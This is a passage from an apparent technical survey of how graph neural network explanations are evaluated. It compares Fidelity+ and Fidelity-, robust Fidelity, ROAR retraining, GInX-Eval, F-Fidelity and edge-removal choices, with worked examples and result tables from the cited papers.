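When *T* contains all the other nodes, this difference is $p(V) - p(\bar{S})$, which is Fidelity+. When *T* is empty, it is $p(S) - p(\varnothing)$, which is a constant minus Fidelity-. SubgraphX therefore maximises a quantity that includes both scores, along with many intermediate cases. In practice, it samples the collections and leaves out distant nodes. The SubgraphX paper also uses the same zeroed features in both the search and the evaluation.

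A method that searches directly for pieces with a large effect on the model should find them. That doesn't make its explanations wrong, but its lead over methods that don't run such a search comes partly from searching for what Fidelity+ measures. The search also takes longer. On molecules of about 25 atoms, SubgraphX scored a Fidelity+ of 0.55 and took 78 seconds per explanation. GNNExplainer scored 0.19 and took 16 seconds. PGExplainer scored 0.18 and took 0.02 seconds, after about six minutes of training.

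### Newer benchmarks

GraphFramEx, the framework of Amara and colleagues, centres its benchmark on the characterization score, which combines Fidelity+ and Fidelity-, and ranks explainers by it. Papers from 2026 still report both metrics, including *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* and the malware detection study that adopted the characterization score. Several recent evaluation frameworks have replaced the two metrics, for different reasons.

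Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, list the criteria used in 19 earlier works. By their count, 16 measured sufficiency or necessity in some form, and only two of those accounted for out-of-distribution inputs. The list includes two evaluations from 2025, of which one measured both properties, the other measured only one, and neither accounted for such inputs.

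The AIM framework is meant for comparing explanations of different models. The AIM paper argues that drops in raw output can't be compared across models, because models differ in the scale of their outputs. AIM therefore records only whether the predicted class changes. To test sufficiency, it samples subgraphs that contain the explanation and counts how often the class stays the same. To test necessity, it samples subgraphs that don't contain the explanation and counts how often the class changes.

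AIM leaves out sparsity on the grounds that it rewards short explanations even if they omit something important. Its definition of necessity partly compensates by penalizing padded explanations, but the formula and the accompanying description differ. In the formula, a sampled subgraph must lack at least part of the explanation. A padded explanation then scores badly, because a subgraph can lack an unimportant node without changing class. In the description, the subgraph contains none of the explanation's nodes, which is a weaker check on padding. In the OR model, the set {A, B} would fail under the formula whenever the sampled subgraph included exactly one of the two features, but would pass under the description.

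The sizes of the explanations are still not matched. In each experiment, Proszewska and Siddharth try nine cut-offs and keep the one that gives the best overlap with the known explanation. Where no explanation is known, they keep the cut-off with the highest sum of sufficiency and necessity. They therefore evaluate every model at the size that favours it most, and in the second case they choose that size using the same scores they report.

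In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) tested eight explainers on ten tasks, generating about two million explanations. They wanted measures that a company could apply to its own data without knowing the right answers, and two of their measures replace the fidelity scores. For both, the evaluator removes edges one at a time, from most to least important, until the prediction changes or the count reaches 100. "Effective compactness" is the number of removals. "Pertinence" is the share of steps at which removing edges in the explainer's order has done more damage to the model's output than removing the same number at random, averaged over at least 30 random orders. The evaluator tests input features similarly, but replaces their values with those of another example instead of removing them.

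Pertinence has the random control built in, at exactly equal size. The results for node classification include the following.

| Explainer | Edge pertinence (high is good) | Edges removed (low is good) | Feature pertinence (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 37 | 0.94 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 38 | 0.94 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 43 | 0.90 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 61 | 0.52 |

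GNNExplainer ranks edges barely better than chance here, although the earlier survey recommended it for this kind of task. It ranks features well. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient and takes about a hundredth of a second. They tested only explainers that had a clear open-source licence, worked on all the tasks and scored both edges and features. These criteria excluded SubgraphX and PGExplainer, so the survey's winner was not tested.

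The new measures also have weaknesses. Pertinence measures how often an explainer beats random removal, but not by how much. It also counts ties as losses, so a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean an explainer is worse than chance. Each explainer is compared with chance only until its own removals change the prediction, so the test may be longer for one explainer than for another.

Effective compactness also has the problem of the default class. If no removal changes the prediction, the formula returns the number of edges in the node's neighbourhood, up to a maximum of 100. A node whose neighbourhood has four edges and whose class never changes therefore scores 4, which looks excellent. Neither measure tests whether the marked features are sufficient on their own, so PGExplainer's odd result on BA-2Motifs would have appeared only as a failure.

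*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes a more radical replacement. It argues that a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects the process that produced the data. Its method trains a new network for each explainer, with a penalty for relying on nodes the explainer did not mark. The score is the percentage by which this network outperforms an ordinary one on graphs unlike those in training. This measures how useful an explanation is for learning the task, not whether it describes the original model.

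The paper also shows how easily later processing can undo a matched size. Each explainer marks the top 30% of nodes, and the evaluator then finds the most common connected fragment among the marked nodes and marks every copy of it. On one set of artificial graphs, this fragment was often a simple path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere. The final explanation then covered the whole graph, which left nothing for the penalty to apply to, and many explainers scored exactly zero.

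### One name, several formulas

Even papers that use Fidelity+ and Fidelity- don't always compute them the same way. Many researchers get the scores from PyTorch Geometric, a software library for graph networks. The documentation for its *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* function cites GraphFramEx, and the function offers the same choice of scoring against the predicted class ("model") or the true label ("phenomenon"). In the "model" version, each score is the share of predictions that change. In the "phenomenon" version, each score is the share that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

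Suppose a multi-class model labels 80 of 100 graphs correctly. Removing the marked features makes 20 correct predictions wrong and 10 wrong predictions correct, and changes 5 wrong predictions to different wrong ones.

- The model version of Fidelity+ is 0.35, because 35 predictions changed.
- The phenomenon version is 0.30, because 30 answers changed between right and wrong.
- The survey's accuracy formula, with the true label in place of the predicted one, gives 0.10, because the 10 repairs cancel half of the 20 errors.

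With only two classes, the first two versions always agree, because changing the predicted class always changes whether the prediction is correct. Neither version can be negative, so this software could not have produced the negative values that make up most of the survey's Fidelity- results for SubgraphX.

A more serious source of confusion is that some papers exchange the two names. Jena, Shivottam and Mishra (2025), in *QGShap*, use a simulated quantum computer to calculate Shapley values for graphs of eight nodes. They define

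$$\text{Fid}^+ = P_{\text{keep}} - P_{\text{base}} \qquad \text{Fid}^- = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{remove}}$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the original probability of the predicted class, and the other two are its probabilities after the evaluator keeps or removes the top-ranked nodes. In the usual terms, their Fid⁺ is Fidelity- with the sign reversed, and their Fid⁻ is Fidelity+. They then describe a good explainer as one with a low Fid⁻, because removing its nodes changes the prediction substantially. By their own formula, a substantial drop makes Fid⁻ high.

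Jena and colleagues report a Fid⁺ of 1.00 for their method on one data set. Their printed formula can't exceed 0.5 there, because with two classes the predicted class starts with a probability of at least 0.5. The figure may be $P_{\text{keep}}$ alone, but the definition doesn't make this clear. They also define sparsity in a special way, as the share of nodes whose importance is below a tenth of the highest, regardless of how many nodes the evaluator removes.

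The paper on out-of-distribution generalization describes Fidelity+ as a removal test, but its formula for Fidelity+ keeps the marked features. Because the paper uses this with the usual formula for the characterization score, worse explainers score higher. In an invented example, removing the features that a good explainer marks changes 80% of predictions, and keeping only those features changes 10%. The paper's formulas would give a higher score to a bad explainer with these two figures reversed.

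| Explainer | Names | Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Usual | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Bad | Usual | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Good | Swapped | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Bad | Swapped | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A reader who interpreted the swapped rows in the usual way would pick the bad explainer and see nothing wrong in the numbers. Proszewska and Siddharth introduce a similar ambiguity by writing "fidelity+ (also called sufficiency)", although their own sufficiency test keeps the explanation in place.

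If a paper's definition is missing or contradicts its text, a random control can help show which score is Fidelity+ and which is Fidelity-. When explanations mark less than half of the input, keeping only random features removes more of the input than deleting them does, so it should usually do more damage to the prediction. In the survey's table, the control's Fidelity- is higher than its Fidelity+ on all six data sets. If another results table shows the opposite pattern for the control, the names are probably swapped.

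## Tests on explanations damaged by a known amount

Nobody knows how the explainers in a benchmark truly rank in quality, so a benchmark can't show whether Fidelity+ and Fidelity- rank them correctly. An evaluator can instead create explanations whose order is known in advance. They start with an explanation that there is good reason to trust, damage it a little more at each step, and check whether the scores get worse as the damage grows.

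### Damaging a planted motif

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues ran this test on four data sets in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are artificial graphs in which small cycles or three-by-three grids are attached to a large branching tree, and the model classifies nodes. In BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, which contains mutagenic molecules, the model classifies whole graphs. The undamaged explanation is the motif that determines the label, which in MUTAG is a nitro group (NO₂) or an amino group (NH₂).

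Zheng and colleagues damaged each explanation by dropping a share of the motif's edges and adding a share of the graph's other edges. Each share took six values from 0 to 0.9, and they drew ten damaged explanations at random for every combination. The edit distance between a damaged explanation and the motif is the total number of edges dropped and added.

Zheng and colleagues compared the scores with the edit distance using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fidelity+, which should fall as the edit distance grows, and 1 for Fidelity-, which should rise. They calculated the correlation separately for each share of added edges and averaged the six results. Within each group only the number of missing motif edges varies, so the test doesn't show whether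 irrelevant additions change the scores. The proofs established that such additions don't change Fidelity+.

The original scores tracked the damage poorly. For a GCN, a standard type of GNN, the correlation for Fidelity+ on Tree-Cycles was 0.229, so explanations that had lost more of the cycle tended to score slightly better. On MUTAG, the correlation for Fidelity+ was −0.190, and the one for Fidelity- had the wrong sign, at −0.276. The GCN's scores roughly followed the damage only on BA-2Motifs, where the correlations were −0.924 for Fidelity+ and 0.819 for Fidelity-.

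### Two bonds without a molecule

Zheng and colleagues attribute these failures to out-of-distribution inputs. A nitro group has two internal bonds, one from the nitrogen to each oxygen. To compute Fidelity-, the evaluator gives the model only those two bonds. The model was trained on whole molecules, so the probability of "mutagenic" may fall merely because the fragment is unlike the training data.

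For one molecule in the case studies, both measures scored a wrong explanation better than the correct one. The wrong explanation was ten edits away and did not contain the correct group. Keeping only the correct group lowered the probability by 0.627, while keeping only the wrong explanation raised it by 0.030. Fidelity+ was 0.697 for the wrong explanation and 0.619 for the correct one.

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, found a similar problem in a network trained on MUTAG. Its internal representations of fragments from a toxic molecule were closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones. They also scored the known explanations, using a version of Fidelity- rescaled so that 1 is perfect. The known explanations scored only about 0.5 on all but one of the data sets that had them. On MNISTbin, where the graphs represent handwritten digits, the exact inverse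 of the known explanation scored best.

Unfamiliar inputs can distort a ranking of explanations because they don't lower every score equally. How unfamiliar a fragment is depends on its size and on whether it is in one piece, and these vary between explanations for reasons unrelated to quality.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with the mean colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the evidence was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

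### What a good explanation should do

Before repairing the scores, Zheng and colleagues define what they should measure. Let *G* be the input graph, $\Psi(G)$ the explanation, and $\hat{Y}$ the model's predicted class. A good explanation satisfies

$$I(\hat{Y}; G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi(G)}) \leq \zeta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\Psi(G)| \leq s$$

for a small $\zeta$ and a small size *s*. The mutual information *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. Here it is conditional on the graph containing the explanation. Among graphs that contain the explanation, then, knowing the rest of the graph should reveal almost nothing more about the predicted class. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

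A parallel definition uses the true label instead of the predicted class. The two definitions can differ. For example, a classifier that always returns the same class is easy to explain, even if the task is complicated. Zheng and colleagues prove that the two are nearly the same for very accurate classifiers, provided that any graph containing another graph's explanation has that same explanation.

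This definition compares realistic graphs with one another, whereas Fidelity- tests the explanation in isolation. Zheng and colleagues construct a case where the difference matters. Their graphs have *n* nodes and many random edges, and some also contain a cycle through all the nodes. A classifier returns class 1 if the graph contains the cycle and is dense enough to be typical. The cycle is an almost perfect explanation by their definition, because nearly every graph is dense enough. But the cycle alone has only *n* edges, too few for the classifier to return class 1, so its Fidelity- score is as bad as possible and no better than that of a large random set of edges.

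One could defend Fidelity- here, since the cycle alone isn't enough for this classifier, although it is enough in almost every graph the classifier will be given. The second fact will probably matter more to someone who wants to understand predictions on real graphs, but it might not to someone checking how the classifier handles fragments.

### Removing a tenth of the edges

The mutual information is impractical to compute because there are too many possible graphs. Zheng and colleagues therefore keep the masking test but remove much less. With *V* as the full set of edges, *S* as the explanation set and *p* as the model's probability for the class being scored, robust Fidelity is

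$$\text{Robust Fidelity+} = \mathbb{E}_R\left[p(V) - p(V \setminus R)\right]$$

$$\text{Robust Fidelity-} = \mathbb{E}_K\left[p(V) - p(S \cup K)\right]$$

where *R* contains each edge of the explanation with probability $\alpha_1$, and *K* contains each edge of the complement with probability $\alpha_2$. So $\alpha_1$ is a removal rate inside the explanation and $\alpha_2$ is a retention rate outside it. At $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the formulas give the original Fidelity+ and Fidelity-. At $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the evaluator removes nothing, and both scores are zero for every explanation.

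Zheng and colleagues chose 0.1 and 0.9, which removes about a tenth of the edges in question, and averaged over 50 random draws. To check that the thinned graphs looked normal, they trained a small network to compress each BA-2Motifs graph into two numbers. The lightly thinned graphs were mixed in with the original graphs, while isolated motifs and graphs without their motifs were far from them.

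The table gives the rank correlations with edit distance. GIN is another standard GNN, which adds up the messages from neighbouring nodes.

| Model | Data set | Fidelity+ (ideal −1) | Robust Fidelity+ (ideal −1) | Fidelity- (ideal 1) | Robust Fidelity- (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
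| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN | MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

In seven of the eight rows, the robust scores track the amount of damage almost perfectly. Five perfect orderings and a sixth with one adjacent pair swapped would give the −0.990 on Tree-Cycles.

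This success depends on the removal rate, however. When Zheng and colleagues varied the rate for the GCN, the correlation on Tree-Cycles turned positive once $\alpha_1$ rose above about 0.2. They could tell that 0.1 worked because they knew the motifs. An evaluator working with real data has no known motifs to check against, and a rate that works for one model may be too high for another.

The theory behind the repair is also narrower than the experiments. It assumes that a classifier becomes less reliable the further an input is from typical graphs. At a distance of *d* edges, the probability that it agrees with the best possible classifier is $(1/(d+1))^{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$, this probability is 71% at one edge and 30% at ten. Under this assumption, Zheng and colleagues conclude that robust Fidelity+ minus robust Fidelity- ranks explainers correctly as graphs become very large.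 But the result covers only explainers that return either the whole motif or nothing. The published proof also shows only that a lower bound on the score rises with the explainer's success rate, which doesn't prove that the score itself rises.

### When the known explanation may be wrong

For the GIN on Tree-Grid, every fidelity score ranks the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because GIN was designed for classifying graphs and generalises poorly to nodes. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures, since the GIN classified 97% of Tree-Grid test nodes correctly and the GCN, whose robust scores were perfect, classified 94%.

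If an explanation has no added edges and is missing almost all of the grid's edges, the evaluator has almost nothing to remove, so robust Fidelity+ must be close to zero. A correlation of 1 means that the intact grid scores even lower. Removing edges from the grid therefore most likely made the GIN *more* confident in the correct class. The model may classify these nodes by some cue other than an intact grid, such as how many neighbours they have.

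If so, the scores were right about the model, and the supposedly perfect explanation was wrong. Zheng and colleagues assume that both networks use the motifs, since both are accurate. But high accuracy shows only that a network has found some cue that works. The damage test treats a planted motif as a faithful explanation when it is only known to be a plausible one.

Abandoning the scores because of out-of-distribution inputs leads to the same difficulty. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that a low fidelity score may mean that the model generalises poorly to altered graphs, not that the explanation is poor. It therefore relies mainly on overlap with explanations marked by people. This avoids out-of-distribution inputs, but it measures how plausible an explanation is to people rather than whether it reflects what the model used.

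### What light removal leaves out

Robust Fidelity avoids strange inputs by testing a weaker claim. If the evaluator removes so few edges that two rarely go at once, the scores are approximately

$$\text{Robust Fidelity+} \approx \alpha_1 \sum_{e \in S} \left[p(V) - p(V \setminus e)\right]$$

$$\text{Robust Fidelity-} \approx (1 - \alpha_2) \sum_{e \in \bar{S}} \left[p(V) - p(V \setminus e)\right]$$

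Each term is the effect of deleting a single edge *e* from the intact graph. Zheng and colleagues set both $\alpha_1$ and $1 - \alpha_2$ to 0.1, so under this approximation the two scores add up to the same total for every explanation, as the original scores do in a model without interaction. Robust Fidelity- then gives no information beyond robust Fidelity+. The approximation is rough for a large complement, because a tenth of its edges may be several edges, but the table is consistent with it. The two robust columns mirror each other, and both fail on Tree-Grid with the GIN.

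Like the repaired score of Azzolin and colleagues, light removal gives little or no credit for redundant evidence. In the OR model, the set {A, B} has a robust Fidelity+ of 0.1² = 0.01, because the output changes only if both features are removed, which happens in one draw out of a hundred. The same set scores 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 in the AND model, where removing either feature changes the output. For a two-bond nitro group, 81% of the draws remove neither bond.

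Damaging a motif can also have a different effect from removing it. In one BA-2Motifs graph from the case studies, removing the whole motif raised the probability by 0.012, while removing a random tenth of it lowered the probability by 0.169 on average. A plausible reason is that the model returns its default class when no motif is present, and this graph already belonged to that class. The robust score correctly picks out the motif here because the model is sensitive to a broken motif, but this doesn't show that the model needs the motif.

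### Retraining without the marked features

Hooker and colleagues retrained the model instead. In their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), the evaluator runs an explainer on every training and test image and replaces the pixels it ranks as most important, say the top 30%, with the mean colour. The evaluator then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with replaced pixels, its accuracy doesn't fall merely because such pixels are unfamiliar. A large loss of accuracy counts in the explainer's favour.

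Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered data sets from three image collections and trained five networks on each. Plain gradients and two refinements of them, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than marking pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the explainer explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If it doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information. The second possibility leaves a serious gap in the test. Suppose a model uses A and ignores B, a perfect copy of A. An explainer that marks A is right, but a network retrained without A will learn to use B, and its accuracy won't fall. They recommend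 testing many removal levels, so that a sudden drop shows when the last copy has been removed. This helps detect redundancy, but it doesn't show which copy the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues' own damage test illustrates how retraining changes what is measured. They generated data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly when those features were removed without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining makes a completely wrong ranking look good.

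The result can be read another way, because all 16 features share a strong noise term and a linear model can use the "uninformative" ones to cancel it. For example, let $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where the label depends on *z* and $\eta$ is noise. On its own, $x_2$ carries no information about the label, but $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z/10$ exactly. A model that computes this difference depends on $x_2$, so removing $x_2$ should ruin its predictions. In the 16-feature experiment, a retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone, so the other 12 are no longer necessary. ROAR correctly identified the features that the task requires, but the test without retraining may also have been correct about the features that the original model used.

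ROAR also produces one result for a whole data set. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR concerns which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to a particular prediction. An explanation of a single molecule or loan refusal is about a particular prediction.

### Holes that give away the class

Retraining creates a further problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the blanked-out areas. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explainer marks the object, so the evaluator blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of the others. A retrained network can still tell where the object was from which side is blank, so accuracy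 stays high and ROAR gives the good explainer a bad score.

Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side is the information about the class that a retrained network can use. The first term on the right comes from the remaining pixels, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The second comes from the mask. The third offsets the second to the extent that the network can't infer the mask from the altered image. If the evaluator fills every hole with the same colour, the network can locate the holes exactly, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information leaks to the network.

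To see how much the masks leak in practice, they trained networks to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the masks alone, with no pixel values. Accuracy reached almost 80% with the most revealing explainer's masks, compared with 85% on the full images.

The leak also makes results inconsistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. With a fixed fill colour, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Filling the holes with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes them hard to spot, raised the correlation to 0.61. Retraining then hardly affected the ranking, so they dropped that step, which cut the time per explainer from 3,903 seconds to 33. The report covers the choice of filling later, with the tests of replacement values.

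An agreement of 0.61 is a sign that one source of error has shrunk, but perfect agreement isn't the right target because the two removal orders test different properties, necessity and sufficiency. A sound explanation can pass one test and fail the other. Rong and colleagues also accept that some disagreement may be legitimate.

### Fine-tuning on reduced graphs

Amara and colleagues extended retraining to graphs with GInX-Eval. They delete the top 10% of edges from every graph, then the top 20%, and so on. At each level they fine-tune the original network on the reduced graphs instead of training a new one from scratch. The GInX score is the share of reduced test graphs that the fine-tuned network gets wrong, so a higher score is better.

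The procedure was checked with three artificial explainers of known quality. Truth marks the known explanation, Inverse marks everything else, and Random marks edges at random. On BA-HouseGrid, whose graphs contain houses or grids, deleting edges in Inverse's order lowered the original network's accuracy even though the house or grid was still there. This loss disappeared after fine-tuning. Accuracy fell sharply after the first 10% of edges were deleted in Truth's order, and after 20% in Random's.

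That is the right order, but it didn't carry over well. On every data set except Benzene, a set of molecules, Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth did. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are so closely correlated that losing a few is as bad as losing them all. A test that can't distinguish the right explanation from random marking is a poor basis for criticising explainers that score about the same as random marking.

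Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, RCExplainer, PGExplainer and Occlusion (which scores each part of the input by removing it) did worse than random, which is harder to dismiss. GInX-Eval also reversed part of the usual ranking. Without fine-tuning, the gradient methods and Occlusion beat GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, which also perturbs the input. With fine-tuning, GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did better on every data set except Benzene. But the deletions still follow each explainer's own masks, so the pattern of missing edges may reveal the class, as holes in images do. If so, an explainer that marks a distinctive structure in each class would look worse than it is.

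Comparing Truth with Inverse is a more convincing use of the method. Deleting Inverse's edges barely reduced accuracy, while deleting Truth's reduced it considerably, so the known explanations contain information that a network needs for these tasks. This supports using them as starting points for a damage test, though it can't confirm that a particular network relied on them before fine-tuning. Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for checking data sets and metrics, not for routine scoring, because it requires a lot of computation.

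### One round of fine-tuning for every explainer

A mask chosen independently of the class can't leak the class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) makes this point for images and trains its networks on masks chosen without regard to the image, the label or the explainer. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine the same idea with removing only a little of the input.

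1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs from which a random share of the features, up to a limit $\beta$, is missing. The default limit is 10%. This copy serves for every explainer.
2. Take an explanation with *s* features and remove a random half of them, but never more than a share $\beta$ of the whole input. For the counterpart of Fidelity-, remove a random half of the complement, under the same limit.
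3. Run the fine-tuned copy on the result and record whether its answer is still correct. Repeat 50 times and average.

The limit keeps the test inputs similar to those seen in fine-tuning. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so the limit is 102. If an explanation marks 51 pixels, the evaluator removes half of them, about 25. If it marks 512, half would be 256, so the evaluator removes only 102.

For their damage test, Zheng and colleagues took the output of an established explainer, rather than known motifs, and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, so that the noisiest version should score worst. They repeated this for explanations covering 5% to 95% of the input and ranked the versions by the area under each curve. The table shows the correlation between the removal scores and the correct order, where −1 is ideal. The robust Fidelity column uses light removal without fine-tuning.

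| Data set | Starting explanation | Fidelity+ | ROAR | Robust Fidelity+ | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Tiny ImageNet (images) | SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
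| PAM (movement sensors) | Integrated Gradients | 0.78 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | Integrated Gradients | −0.94 | not tested | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity is best or joint best in every row. It beats robust Fidelity only on CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM and the related method LayerCAM, where its own ranking is still far from perfect. ROAR's 0.99 in the Grad-CAM row means that it almost always ranked noisier explanations as better. Mask leakage would produce this, because removing the pixels in a clean Grad-CAM explanation leaves a hole with a recognisable shape, and noise breaks up that shape.

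The sufficiency tests needed less improvement. On both image collections, all four methods ranked the explanations almost perfectly when they removed the least important pixels. The clearest gain was for a recurrent network on Boiler, a set of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults. The correlation, ideally 1, was 0.22 for Fidelity-, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for robust Fidelity- and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

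For text, the ordinary scores were already nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to how much accuracy each model loses when features are missing. Blanking a random 10% of pixels cut a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 73% to 42%, while blanking 10% of the words cut a recurrent text model's accuracy only from 82% to 80%. They recommend running this quick check first and using the ordinary scores if accuracy drops little. The advice is sensible, but the text models were small and trained for a single task, and larger language models may behave differently.

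Like retraining, fine-tuning means scoring a model other than the one that produced the predictions. F-Fidelity therefore drops an assumption from Zheng and colleagues' earlier paper, which treated the model as a black box that an evaluator can't retrain. The fine-tuned copy stays closer to the original than a ROAR network does, because it starts from the original's weights and is trained with only light, random masking. After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 network's accuracy on intact images was 73.1%, against 73.2% before. But two models with the same accuracy can reach their predictions in different ways, and the copies didn't always keep the original's accuracy. One Boiler model improved from 82% to 86%. Zheng and colleagues also found that raising $\beta$ makes the copy more robust, but its predictions then match the original's less often.

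The limit on removal especially weakens the sufficiency test. If an explanation marks 51 of 1,024 pixels, the evaluator would need to remove the other 973 to test whether those 51 are enough on their own, but F-Fidelity removes only 102. The copy still receives about 90% of the image, however small the explanation is, so a good score shows only that removing a random tenth of the background has little effect.

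The test has a right answer only if the starting explanation is better than random. Hooker and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, the starting point for the sensor and text data, was not better than random on images. Noise is also easy to detect, and real explainers make systematic errors as well. A score that detects random noise may still fail to separate two explainers that are wrong in different ways, or to detect explanations built to deceive.

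*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* observes that these methods change the evaluator's perturbation and leave the explanation as it is. Many explainers also perturb the input while searching for an explanation, and the model's reaction to strange inputs may mislead them then. A better evaluation can reveal the resulting errors but can't prevent them.

### Inferring the size of an explanation

The limit on removal can also help an evaluator decide how many features to mark. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 200 form a digit, and the explainer ranks every digit pixel above every background pixel. The evaluator removes half of the marked pixels, up to a limit of 50.

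- With up to 100 pixels marked, the evaluator removes half of them, all from the digit. Marking more pixels means removing more of the digit, so the score rises.
- With between 100 and 200 marked, the evaluator always removes 50 digit pixels. The score stays level.
- With more than 200 marked, the 50 removed pixels include some background. At 400 marked, on average only 25 come from the digit, so the score falls.

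The score starts to fall at 200, the size of the digit. Azzolin and colleagues' proposed fix for padded explanations relies on the same dilution.

Raising the limit to 200 pixels makes the level stretch begin at the digit's size instead of ending there. The evaluator reaches this limit only when 400 pixels are marked. Between 200 and 400 marked pixels, the number removed grows while the digit's share of them shrinks, so the average number removed from the digit stays at 100. An evaluator who doesn't know the digit's size can try several limits and see which end of the stretch stays in the same place.

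Zheng and colleagues prove a general version for inputs whose features fall into tiers of equal influence. If the explainer ranks features by their Shapley values, the score can only rise or stay level until the explanation covers the top tier, and can only fall or stay level once the explanation exceeds both that tier and the size at which the limit takes effect. They tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, rescaled so the digit filled 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the picture. The level stretches appeared where predicted, although their corners were rounded because pixels within a digit aren't all equally important.

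The method depends on a correct ranking, which is usually what an evaluator wants to check. If an explainer ranks some background pixels among the most important, the dilution starts early and the turning point no longer marks the true size. Many real inputs may have no true size, because importance declines gradually across features. The curve is most useful when an evaluator already trusts the ranking and has to choose how many of the top features to keep.

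## Tests that change how a graph edge is removed

Even with a fine-tuned network, an evaluator must choose how to remove an edge. One method, deletion, takes the edge out of the graph, so the network recomputes everything that depends on which edges exist, such as each node's number of neighbours. Another, silencing, leaves the edge in place but sets the message it carries to zero. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni compared the two in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* and found that the choice often determines which of two explanations scores better.

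### A node with three incoming edges

Suppose a node receives the messages 3, 9 and 6 from its three neighbours and averages them, which gives 6. If an evaluator deletes the edges that carry 3 and 9, the node has one neighbour left and the average is still 6. If the evaluator silences those edges instead, the node still has three neighbours, but two of them send zero, so the average is (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2.

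Deletion gives the surviving message a weight of 1, while silencing leaves its weight at 1/3. If the prediction depends only on the average of the messages, the two removed edges have a Fidelity+ of 0 under deletion and look unnecessary. Silencing reduces the average by two thirds, so Fidelity+ may be large. Both results are accurate, but deletion tests how the network handles a node with a single neighbour, while silencing keeps the number of neighbours fixed and tests how much the prediction depended on the two messages.

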